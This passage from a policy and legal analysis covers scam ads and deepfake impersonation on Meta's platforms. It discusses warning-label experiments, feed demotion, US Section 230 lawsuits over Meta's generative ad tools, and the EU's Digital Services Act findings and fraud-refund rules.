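| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | 78.9% |

The warning cut reliance on the deepfakes by 31 to 39 points, yet about half the warned participants still relied on them. Even among those who accepted that the video was fake, 45% to 54% based their verdict on it. The warning also reduced belief in the real recordings, so a mistaken label could discredit an honest person's video. The fictional setting may have inflated the deepfakes' remaining influence, because some participants may have judged the story as they would a film. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same partial effect among 1,250 people in Britain in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*,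 which used a fake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run.

In the three experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, most participants who thought the video was fake pointed to visual defects or similar clues in the video, and only 20% to 43% mentioned the warning. Warnings may become less effective as those defects disappear.

Labelling content as AI-made does not necessarily make it less persuasive. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that a policy message was as persuasive with an AI label as without one. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made British adults rate texts as less accurate but did not change their support for the policies described. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research on misleading posts in which AI-origin labels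 reduced belief but had little effect on whether people intended to engage, while labels warning of possible deception did more to discourage sharing.

Honest advertisers use AI too. Meta's Advantage+ tool generates pictures for anybody who buys ads, so a label reading only "AI-generated" would appear on both a real shop's ad and a fake Martin Lewis endorsement. A warning that Lewis never made the recording would distinguish the fake, but the platform would first have to establish that he hadn't. None of these label experiments measured payments. The Alipay test did, but its warnings described fraud and did not mention AI.

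### Lowering a post's rank

A platform can also use its detection systems to rank a fake lower in the feed. The lower rank takes effect before the viewer sees the post and doesn't depend on the viewer noticing or believing a label. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that EU guidance links labelling to other measures, including demotion and removal.

Several platforms adopted this approach in 2026. LinkedIn introduced software that reduces recommendations of low-quality AI posts, and Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. These are announcements without measured effects. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 9.31% of Instagram's decisions in the EU's moderation database between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned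 synthetic media, and that Instagram removed or demoted the content in 99.97% of those cases. The 99.97% figure combines removal and demotion and does not show how many views either prevented.

The closest thing to a test is the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which untrustworthy posts took up more of the feed without Meta's ranking and penalties. But the experiment removed the whole ranking system at once, and it did not concern AI.

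How much a demotion reduces exposure depends on its size. For a viewer who did not follow the account, the invented giveaway post scored 0.100 and the bank's notice scored 0.028. Halving the giveaway's score would still leave it well ahead. X would have to cut that score by more than 72% to put the notice first.

The definition of AI content matters as much as the size of the penalty. Snapchat's rule covers wholly AI-generated videos, but many of the fake Keir Starmer announcements on TikTok combine real footage with a synthetic voice. A rule like Snapchat's would not lower the ranking of those videos, while a harmless cartoon made entirely with AI would no longer be recommended.

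## US lawsuits over scam ads

Platforms mostly decide for themselves whether to label, delay or demote a suspected fake. In the United States, people who lost money to scam ads and people whose faces appeared in them have sued Meta. The outcome of most of these suits depends on whether Meta is protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields internet services from liability for what other people post.

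None of the cases below has reached trial. Judges have mostly ruled on motions to dismiss, where they assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether the law would offer a remedy. The statements below about Meta's conduct are therefore allegations unless a judge has made a finding.

### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. According to Meta's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2026), this defence applies if the defendant runs an online service, the information comes from another provider, and the claim treats the defendant as the publisher of that information.

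In scam-ad cases, the parties argue mostly about who provided the information in the ad. Section 230 defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the advertiser and the platform can both be providers of the same ad.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, holds that a platform helps to develop unlawful content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. This material contribution test comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose flatmates by the same criteria, which could break housing discrimination law. The court denied the site immunity for those questions but granted it for an open box where users wrote whatever they liked.

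Providing a neutral tool, one that people can use for lawful or unlawful ends, does not count as contributing to unlawful content. In a 2009 case, Google kept its immunity even though its software had suggested keywords to advertisers accused of fraud. A service also keeps its immunity if it knows the content is unlawful. Courts reason that if a complaint alone created liability, services would delete lawful posts to be safe or stop looking for unlawful ones.

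The immunity does not cover federal criminal prosecutions, federal intellectual property claims or claims that a company broke its own enforceable promises. It is also a defence, so Meta has to show that it applies.

### Forrest v. Meta

In 2019 the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest learned that Facebook ads were using his name and likeness to promote cryptocurrency and other fraudulent investments. Eric Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* recounts that Forrest complained repeatedly, wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg and sued in a California state court in 2021. The court dismissed the suit in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. Forrest amended his complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court.

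In June 2024 federal judge P. Casey Pitts let part of the suit continue, including claims for negligence and misuse of Forrest's likeness. Forrest alleged that scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software determined how the finished ads looked. According to his complaint, the software mixed and matched pictures, video, text and audio, and used generative AI to produce versions viewers were more likely to respond to. Pitts held that this raised a factual dispute about whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to the unlawful parts of the ads.

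Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who has studied Section 230 for decades, thinks the ruling was too generous to Forrest. Pitts acknowledged that Forrest had not clearly alleged how the tools worked or what they added to the ads. Goldman compares the allegations to those in the Google keyword case and expects that some judges would have demanded more detail.

On 10 August 2026 Pitts sanctioned Meta for failing to preserve data on how its tools had altered the ads. Meta argued that it had needed two years to discover the data in its own systems, a claim Pitts called "simply not credible", according to AFP. He found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm. Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) dates Meta's duty to keep evidence to 2019, when Forrest's lawyers put the company on notice.

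Pitts ordered Meta to pay Forrest's fees and costs and imposed three other remedies. Meta may not argue that Forrest failed to prove something that the lost data could have proved. Where Meta lacks complete records of an ad as users saw it, the court will presume that the ad included every alteration Meta's systems created for it. If a jury finds that Meta lost the data on purpose, it may also infer that the data would have hurt Meta.

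The presumption fills much of the gap that Goldman identified, but it does not decide whether Meta is immune. Suppose the records show that Meta's system prepared a brighter background and a new sentence promising guaranteed returns for one fake Forrest ad. The court would presume that both reached users, but Forrest would still have to argue that they contributed to what made the ad unlawful. That is much easier to argue for the sentence than for the background.

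When AFP reported the sanctions, the case was still at a preliminary stage, and Meta was expected to seek dismissal on immunity grounds at a hearing by the end of 2026.

### Suddeth v. Meta

On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, who sits on the same federal court as Pitts, ruled in two cases about pump-and-dump schemes. In such a scheme, scammers persuade people to buy a stock, the buying pushes up the price, and the scammers' partners sell before it collapses. In both cases the stock was that of a small Chinese company, and Facebook and Instagram ads led victims to WhatsApp groups run by supposed experts.

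John Suddeth, an investment adviser in Florida, was one of the people the scammers impersonated. *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes ads with his name, his photograph and invented quotations. In one WhatsApp group, somebody posing as Suddeth urged members to buy shares in Pheton Holdings and predicted a price of $45 to $50 that week. On 29 July 2025, Pheton lost roughly 90% of its market value within minutes.

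Suddeth and other financial professionals argued that Meta had helped develop the ads by amplifying them. Seeborg called this theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions. In one, a mother sued a website whose features had allegedly facilitated the drug sale that led to her son's death. In the other, a plaintiff sued the dating app Grindr after men he had met there assaulted him when he was underage. In both cases, the appeals court treated the features that connected users as neutral tools. Seeborg reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to use Suddeth's likeness and invent his endorsement.

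Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools "may well have played a role" in the fraud's success. But under his reasoning, an impersonated person could not overcome Meta's Section 230 defence just by proving that its auction favours fakes over genuine ads.

The advisers also argued that a false endorsement violates intellectual property rights, which Section 230 exempts from its immunity. Seeborg replied that in the Ninth Circuit the exemption covers only established federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. A person's right to control the use of their face comes from state law, so most victims of a deepfake ad could not use the exemption. The advisers' contract claim also failed, because he read Meta's terms as imposing duties on advertisers but not committing Meta to any specific action.

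Seeborg allowed the advisers to amend their complaint. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the advisers then dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had happened only inside WhatsApp chats. Meta called the concession "fatal" because other users wrote those messages. In the latest reported step in the case, a hearing on 6 August, the judge described Meta's arguments as "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

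### Bouck v. Meta

The plaintiffs in the other case were investors who bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. Some of the ads impersonated Savita Subramanian, Bank of America's head of US equity strategy, and offered free training with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30% to 40%. Others used Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television programme *Shark Tank*. Investors say the scheme cost them more than $300 million, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. Federal prosecutors have charged seven people in China over the scheme.

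The investors alleged that the scammers used three of Meta's advertising tools to make at least 86 variations of ads featuring Subramanian. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of Seeborg's ruling. He held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its AI had generated some of the false statements. He also cited the test in which Reuters' Jeff Horwitz saw Meta's tool turn his question into new promises. Seeborg acknowledged that the tools would not have produced such language without the scammers' prompts, but he still considered it Meta's creation.

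To hold Meta liable, the investors had to overcome its immunity and also show that it could have knowingly aided the fraud. Meta replied that software reviews its ads and does not catch every violation. Seeborg found this reply "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software. He also thought the ads were so absurd that a jury could infer Meta's knowledge from their passing review. At 30% a day, for example, $1,000 would grow to about $190,000 in 20 trading days.

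In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects that Meta had no specific knowledge in any ordinary sense. She argues that the ruling penalises the company for having automated review instead of none. She also asks how investors could reasonably have relied on an ad so ridiculous that it was obviously fraudulent. By the same reasoning, victims of a convincing deepfake could more easily explain why they believed it, but would find it harder to prove that Meta knew it was fake.

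Seeborg allowed the investors to proceed with their claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud. This part of the ruling concerned Meta's own AI, so it did not depend on whether the picture of Subramanian was a deepfake.

### Whether optimising an ad differs from spreading it

Seeborg applied the same rule in both cases. The ads were unlawful because of the false statements in them, and a platform loses its immunity only if it contributes to those statements. Writing part of a false statement counts as contributing, but choosing who sees it does not. The outcomes differed because Suddeth's complaint blamed only the scammers for creating the ads, while the Bouck investors alleged that Meta's software had helped create them.

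Those differences are between the two complaints, and the ads themselves may have been made the same way. If the scammers who impersonated Suddeth also used Meta's generative tools, his lawyers might have gotten past Section 230 by alleging it.

Meta's tools do several things between choosing an audience and writing a lie:

| What Meta's system does | Source of the false claim | Treatment in court |
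|---|---|---|
| Chooses which users see a finished ad | Scammer | Protected in Suddeth |
| Selects images, layout and placement (Flexible Format) | Scammer | Part of the Bouck complaint that survived in March |
| Recombines the advertiser's pictures, text and audio for each viewer (Dynamic Creative) | Scammer's parts, Meta's combination | Similar allegations survived in Forrest and Bouck |
| Writes new text or generates images (Advantage+ Creative) | Partly Meta's software | The clearest ground for denying immunity in Bouck |

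The harm from optimising a scam ad is hard to distinguish from the harm from spreading it. Suppose a scammer uploads ten finished ads with an average sign-up rate of 1% and a best rate of 2%. If Meta's system finds the best ad and shows it to 100,000 people, the scammer gets about 2,000 sign-ups, instead of the 1,000 expected from showing all ten equally. Victims would lose as much if Meta's AI had written the ads. But on Seeborg's reasoning, Meta would probably be immune if the scammer wrote them and could be liable if its own software did.

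The distinction is sounder when it is based on authorship, the statute's criterion, because one can compare what the scammer entered with what the user saw. Software that adds a promise of its own, as in Horwitz's test, has contributed a new false claim, but if it only enlarges a button, the claim is still entirely the scammer's.

Dynamic Creative is harder to classify, because a new combination can be false even if Meta supplied none of its parts. A scammer might upload a photograph of Subramanian for one ad and the sentence "I doubled my money in a week" for another. If the software puts them together, she appears to say something that neither ad attributed to her. Meta could respond with *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google*, a 2019 appeals decision that it cites in its brief. The court held that search engines were immune even though they had turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins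 on a map. However, the pins repeated the scammers' false information in another form, while the invented Subramanian quotation would be a new falsehood.

Seeborg went further than this comparison supports. He read the Forrest ruling as accepting that optimising an ad's appearance to increase engagement was enough to defeat immunity. A brighter picture may draw more people to a false claim, but so does better targeting, which he held to be protected. The reasoning about generated text does not have this weakness.

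Whether a tool contributes to the alleged wrong also depends on the claim. An investor complains of false promises, so a tool that writes promises is relevant. Forrest complains that the ads used his face, and a tool that only adds text to a scammer's picture of him contributes less obviously to that use. His case would be stronger if the records showed that Meta's software had altered his image or generated words he appeared to endorse.

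Not all courts elsewhere consider choosing an audience neutral. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech. According to Goldman's *Rounding Up Three Recent Section 230 Decisions*, a Delaware judge followed that decision in former governor Mike Huckabee's suit against Meta over fake endorsements of cannabis products. Huckabee still lost because the Arkansas law he invoked required Meta to have misused his likeness knowingly, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Huckabee Suit Against Meta Over Fake CBD Ads*.

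In the Ninth Circuit case *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's ranking had promoted "toxic posts" in Myanmar because users were more likely to interact with them. Concurring judges wrote that their court had read the immunity too broadly. Goldman nevertheless told American Banker that the Ninth Circuit still rejects arguments based on algorithms, and he regards the Forrest ruling and the March ruling in Bouck as outliers.

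### Meta's case for immunity

Meta has a strong argument from precedent, since most scam-ad suits resemble claims that a publisher should have removed content. Meta also argues in its brief that its tools are available to every advertiser and that scammers abuse them. An honest broker and a fraudster can both request ten versions of an ad, and the software does not distinguish between them.

Meta also warns against making knowledge a basis for liability. The concern is valid because the company's penalty bids depend on its own estimates of fraud risk. If every estimate of 80% became evidence that Meta knew about a fraud, the company would have a reason to stop making them. Users might then see more scams, and honest advertisers the software wrongly rated as risky might lose their accounts.

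That warning applies less to the ruling in Bouck than to a general duty to remove scams. Meta could keep scoring advertisers and withhold its text and image generators from those it suspects. It would lose some revenue from honest advertisers it wrongly suspects, but it wouldn't have to judge every ad that users upload. Goldman sees a larger risk. He writes that if plaintiffs can defeat immunity by describing routine optimisation as authorship, Meta faces potentially ruinous liability for third-party ads, because many people could bring the same claim.

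### How securities law ended Bouck

On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed Bouck under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. The act blocks large class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with trading in nationally listed securities. The investors had sued under state law, and China Liberal Education's shares traded on Nasdaq.

The investors overcame Meta's Section 230 immunity by arguing that Meta had helped to make the false statements, but this argument then worked against them. To avoid the 1998 act, they said that the statements had only drawn them into the WhatsApp groups and were not material to their decision to buy. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, quotes Judge Seeborg's view that they were "trying to have it both ways". Seeborg reasoned that if the statements were material, the act barred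 the suit, and if they were not, the claims failed anyway.

On 17 July another judge in the same district applied this reasoning to dismiss two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, about shares in Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics. The plaintiffs alleged losses of nearly $30 million. Law360's headline, "Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now", suggests the dismissals may not be final.

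The investors could in theory sue under federal securities law instead. In Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026), the law professor Seth Oranburg argues that a platform might count as the "maker" of a fraudulent statement if its AI has ultimate authority over the ad's content. That is the Supreme Court's standard, but no court has applied it to an AI advertising tool. Advertisers can reject the AI's text, as Horwitz did in his test, which weakens the argument. Private plaintiffs also cannot sue someone for only helping another person break the federal rule. Goldman doubts that the Bouck investors will try a federal securities claim.

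The 1998 act is probably a smaller obstacle in many cryptocurrency cases, because a fake coin or trading website is not a nationally listed security. In September 2026, three people from Florida, Georgia and Illinois filed a proposed class action over fraudulent crypto ads, alleging that Meta helped create, place and target them (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

### Suits over Meta's own promises

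Some plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over what Meta has said about scams. The Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington, DC, on 21 April 2026 on behalf of local Facebook users. The group alleges that Meta misled users about their safety while charging high-risk advertisers more and continuing to deliver their ads, according to Tech Justice Law's *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a page by the group's lawyers. The group wants damages, Meta's profits from the conduct and a court order.

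Meta moved to dismiss in June. It argues that its users agreed to sue only in California, so the group cannot sue for them in Washington. It also argues that a court could judge a statement such as "aggressively fights fraud and scams" only by examining which ads Meta removed, and that Section 230 protects those decisions. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in the Grindr case.

One answer is that Meta could avoid liability for a misleading statement by correcting it, without removing any more ads. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reported in July that the Consumer Federation told the Washington court that Meta wants "sweeping immunity" the law does not provide. No ruling on the motion has been reported, so it is unclear whether the court will accept the distinction between Meta's own statements and the ads it carries.

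Judges in northern California disagree about whether Meta's terms contain a promise. Seeborg found only aspirations in the terms he examined. Judge Jeffrey White let contract claims over scam ads proceed because Meta's standards promised to "remove content that purposefully deceives", according to Courthouse News. In September 2026, Meta asked the Ninth Circuit to end a suit by Facebook users over fake ads. It argued that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). The users had argued in July that Meta has the capacity to keep scammers off Facebook (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026).

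In June 2026, Meta won a lawsuit in Baltimore brought by the owners of a real estate company. The owners alleged that fraudsters broke into their vacant houses, changed the locks and advertised the houses on Facebook Marketplace and Instagram. They wanted Meta to check who owned a property before listing it. Judge George Russell held that Section 230 protected Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*. The owners did not allege any use of AI, and their proposal of a feasible check did not overcome Meta's immunity.

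### Governments as plaintiffs

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 over scam ads and harm to children. Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026. Citing the internal documents, the county alleges that Meta's platforms are involved in about a third of all successful scams in the United States. On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case.

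Rhode Island's examples include ads that impersonated a senior Bank of America executive and an ad, run in more than 2,000 versions, that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days. Stanciuc reports that the state wants civil penalties, refunds, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. The state's allegation that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers follows the theory that survived in Bouck. The 1998 act should be less of a problem because the state is suing under its own consumer protection law and is not a class of investors.

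Section 230 applies to civil claims under state law even when a government brings them. Goldman told American Banker that the law could shield Meta from Santa Clara County's suit.

### The complaint about fake recovery ads

On 10 November 2026, Sean Evans filed a proposed class action over synthetic impersonation and the targeting of past victims (Richards, 2026, *Meta class action alleges company profits from Facebook crypto scam ads*). Evans says that a Facebook ad led him to invest about $50,000 with a supposed crypto firm called Paxvestors, and that he recognised the scam when the firm demanded a tax before he could withdraw his money.

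Meta's systems then allegedly began showing him ads for services that recover stolen cryptocurrency. Some appeared to come from a real law firm that represents Meta. The fake page used the firm's own New York address and phone number, along with AI-generated videos of its lawyers. Evans says he kept paying a man who posed as one of the partners, and that he borrowed $100,000 to do so. He puts his total loss at $800,000, most of which would have gone to the fake recovery service.

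The alleged sequence resembles a pattern Meta's staff observed, in which people who click on one scam ad tend to see more. Martin Richardson, a lawyer in a British group action against Meta, told American Banker that fraudsters approach nearly all victims again with recovery scams, and that he believes Meta's algorithm helps them. But the scammers may have found Evans without any prediction by Meta, because they had his contact details from the first fraud and advertisers can upload lists of people they want to reach.

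Under the reasoning in Suddeth, Section 230 would probably protect Meta's role in targeting the ads in either case. Evans also alleges that Meta's tools built the ads' images and wording, a claim closer to the one in Bouck. If he can show that Meta's software made the videos of the lawyers, he could argue that Meta helped create the impersonation. If the scammers made the videos elsewhere and uploaded them, he would have to rely on whatever Meta's tools added afterwards.

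## The European Union's case against Meta

In the American suits, Meta's immunity mostly depends on who created the false statement in an ad. European law also limits platforms' liability for what advertisers post, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) adds duties that apply regardless of who wrote the ad. The European Commission enforces these duties for the largest platforms. On 3 December 2026, it announced its preliminary view that Meta had breached them by failing to protect users from scam ads.

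### A duty to manage risk

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a platform is not liable for an illegal ad unless it knows about the ad and fails to act quickly. Anyone bringing a case on this basis must identify a specific ad and prove that the platform knew about it.

Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from how their services work, including the spread of illegal content, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Under Article 34, platforms must consider how their recommender systems and their systems for selecting and presenting ads affect each risk. Article 35 lists changes to both kinds of system among the possible remedies, so these duties cover engagement ranking and the ad auction.

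Meta can therefore comply even if some scam ads get through, and a breach does not require proof that a particular ad cost a particular person money. Missing one Elon Musk deepfake would not put Meta in breach. But it could be in breach if it did nothing for years despite knowing that people who click on such deepfakes are shown more of them, even if it removed every ad that users reported. This approach has weaknesses, since lawyers can argue for a long time about what counts as "proportionate" and victims receive nothing from a fine.

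### The findings of 3 December 2026

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads have generated billions of impressions in the EU. These figures cover scam ads of every kind. They cannot be compared with Meta's own estimate of 15 billion impressions a day worldwide, because the announcement gives no period for them. The Commission relied on published evidence, Meta's replies to its questions, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The Austrian regulator had commissioned the count of 634,041 ads. In December 2025, a Commission spokesman told Reuters that there were "doubts about compliance".

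The Commission says that Meta did not sufficiently assess several tactics that scammers use repeatedly, including AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. It does not say how many ads used this tactic. Assessing each tactic matters because different tactics need different remedies. For example, face matching can catch ads that impersonate Martin Lewis, but it can't detect a fake shop.

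The Commission also found Meta's countermeasures too weak. Meta had identified scam ads as a risk in its first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram, and the risk stayed largely unchanged throughout. Meta did not have adequate ways to spot the fake accounts that scammers use to publish ads in bulk, often automatically. Users who recognised scam ads lacked adequate tools to report them.

*EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. The company said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams and again cited its removal of 159 million ads. *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote "We flat out reject this" and argued that the Commission had left out work that users do not see.

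Meta's removal figures are relevant to the charge of weak countermeasures, but not to the charge that it failed to study the AI impersonation ads. If scammers attempted far more fraud over those years, a constant level of risk could mean that Meta's countermeasures had improved. Outsiders cannot test that argument because the Commission has not published the measurements behind "largely unchanged". The Commission's finding about reporting tools weakens another of Meta's arguments, that user reports of scam ads have fallen, because people file fewer reports when reporting is difficult.

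BEUC welcomed the findings. Meta had rejected 43% of the notices from BEUC's member groups. In *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, also calls on the Commission to investigate TikTok and Google. If Meta alone tightened its checks, some scammers would probably move their budgets to TikTok or Google.

### Screening and reporting, but not ranking

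The Commission suggests six measures:

- Find out who is behind each ad, for example through advertiser verification.
- Let users easily report large numbers of suspected scam ads.
- Use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in risk assessments.
- Exchange warning signals with trusted third parties, including banks.
- Give human reviewers enough training and resources.
- Detect and act on scam ads, both before and after somebody reports them.

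None of these mentions the auction, the predictions behind it or the personalisation that shows more scam ads to people who have clicked on one. The list only gives examples, and its last item is broad enough to include changes to ad delivery. But the case as announced is about screening and reporting, though the DSA would allow the Commission to go further.

It is practical to start with screening because a blocked ad needs no ranking, and a regulator can check whether Meta verifies advertisers far more easily than whether it has adjusted its predictions correctly. According to the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's own documents indicate that it could introduce universal verification in any country within six weeks. If it did so in all 27 EU countries, a blocked advertiser could not simply shift from Austria to Germany, though the ads could still move outside the EU.

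Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, how many people see a suspect's ads depends on the ad auction. Verification would stop some of these advertisers, but the rest would still benefit from Meta's predictions about who is likely to respond. The Commission could ask Meta to choose a person's next ads without using their clicks on ads it later removed as scams. It could also ask for penalty bids high enough to keep suspects from winning auctions. Either change would reduce exposure to scams without requiring Meta to prove fraud.

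### What a fine would cost

Meta may now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can adopt a non-compliance decision and fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The amount would depend on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. ABC News reports that Meta's 2025 revenue was above $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion.

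The DSA sets no deadline for the decision. The Commission fined X over its checkmark and other breaches almost two years after opening its case against the company. It opened the investigation of Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings.

The size of the fine would determine whether it exceeds Meta's earnings from scam ads in the EU. If the EU accounts for a fifth of the $7 billion a year that Meta estimated it earned from high-risk scam ads, those earnings would total $4.2 billion over three years. The largest possible fine would be almost three times that sum, while $1 billion, the most that Meta's staff expected in penalties, would be about a quarter of it.

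A single fine also does little to change the profit on the next scam ad. Article 76 of the DSA partly addresses this by allowing daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if a company ignores a decision. On annual turnover of $200 billion, the maximum is about $27 million a day, more than the roughly $19 million a day that Meta estimated it earned from high-risk scam ads worldwide. But Meta could stop the penalties by adopting the required measures, even if many scam ads remained.

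### Making platforms pay for losses

The EU has also agreed rules under which a platform may have to cover money that people lose to fraud. They are part of the Payment Services Regulation, which the Commission proposed in June 2023, according to the law firm Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026). Member state governments adopted the agreed text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to Council voting records cited in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026).

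The regulation is not yet law. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). It will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so if it enters into force in January 2027, it will apply from October 2028.

Victims seek refunds from their bank first. The agreed text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires a bank to refund a consumer in full if a fraudster posed as that bank through its own channels, such as its phone number or email address. The rule also covers copies of the bank's website, so it could apply to somebody who followed a Facebook ad to a cloned banking page. The victim must report the fraud to the bank and the police without undue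 delay. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it must prove any claim that the customer was grossly negligent.

Most victims of the deepfakes in the Commission's findings would not qualify for an automatic refund, because the fraudster posed as Elon Musk or an investment adviser. According to the text, automatically refunding every fraud would be very costly for banks and might make customers less careful. Article 65 gives these victims narrower protection. If a bank has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and fails to suspend the payment, the customer does not bear the loss, unless the customer acted fraudulently. An unusual payment alone is not sufficient reason for suspicion.

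According to the law firm Linklaters, online platforms will be liable to payment companies that have reimbursed defrauded customers if the platforms were told about the fraudulent content and did not remove it. In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, its chief negotiator, René Repasi, called this provision a win. A fake endorsement from Musk could cost Meta money if the provision covers refunds under Article 65, but most fake celebrity endorsements would fall outside it if it covers only refunds for bank impersonation.

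BEUC's *More protection when making payments* puts the average consumer loss from a payment fraud at €2,155. Suppose 20 people each lose that amount through the same ad for a fake banking site, a bank reports the ad after the fifth payment, and the victims' banks refund them all.

| What the platform does | Victims | Banks bear | Platform pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the ad at once, and no later payments follow | 5 | €10,775 | €0 |
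| Ignores the report | 20 | €10,775 | €32,325 |

The first five losses stay with the banks in both cases, because the platform did not know about the ad. Many scam ads end within hours, so they would often be gone before any bank could report them. Scammers could also replace a reported ad with a new version, which the bank would have to report too unless the law treats it as the same content. Banks must also establish which ad led to a payment.

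The regulation makes reports more likely because banks must inform platforms without undue delay when a fraud starts with online content. Banks can also apply to become trusted flaggers. A bank gains from reporting an ad early because the platform may have to cover later losses.

Under a separate rule in Article 59b, very large platforms must ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation before the ad appears. They must try to check that proof against official registers, and refuse the ad if the advertiser provides none. Like Google's policy in Taiwan, this works only if the platform recognises an ad as financial. A scammer could also copy a real firm's registration number. Under the agreed text, obeying this rule may help a platform meet its DSA duties but will not necessarily be enough.

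### Britain and the $9.3 billion estimate

In Britain, a regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, according to a Reuters story republished by the Pulitzer Prizes. That was more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. The figure covers Meta's products in general, including WhatsApp, and doesn't measure scam ads or AI impersonation separately.

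Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, and the platforms contribute nothing. The Labour government reportedly planned to make technology companies liable, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) saw no progress by December 2025. The Payment Systems Regulator had instead proposed publishing data on the companies whose services people most often report fraudsters using to contact them. The data could embarrass Meta and help users, but the banks would still bear the losses.

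Meta's staff gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of the company's risks for 2025. One analysis calculated that rules in Europe and Britain making Meta liable for its users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion, though Reuters does not give the period or the assumptions behind this estimate. That is more than the $7 billion Meta estimated it earned in a year from high-risk scam ads worldwide. The EU's final rule is much narrower than the one Meta feared, since a platform can avoid paying by removing what banks report.

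Full liability might have made verifying advertisers worthwhile. If the $9.3 billion were an annual cost and verification cut losses by 29%, the largest reduction in scam ads in Meta's tests, it would save about $2.7 billion a year. Meta estimated that universal verification would cost $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $9.9 billion in the first year. If Europe and Britain accounted for a quarter of that, verification there would cost about $2.5 billion and roughly pay for itself.

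Australia is taking a broader approach, but most of its rules are not yet in force. In May 2026 the government designated banks, telecoms companies and key digital platforms as the first sectors under its Scams Prevention Framework, according to the Australian Treasury (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the framework provides for dispute resolution and damages claims against companies in all three sectors, and that the government has proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000. Companies had to join the complaints scheme by 1 September 2026, but most other duties start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page by the financial regulator ASIC.

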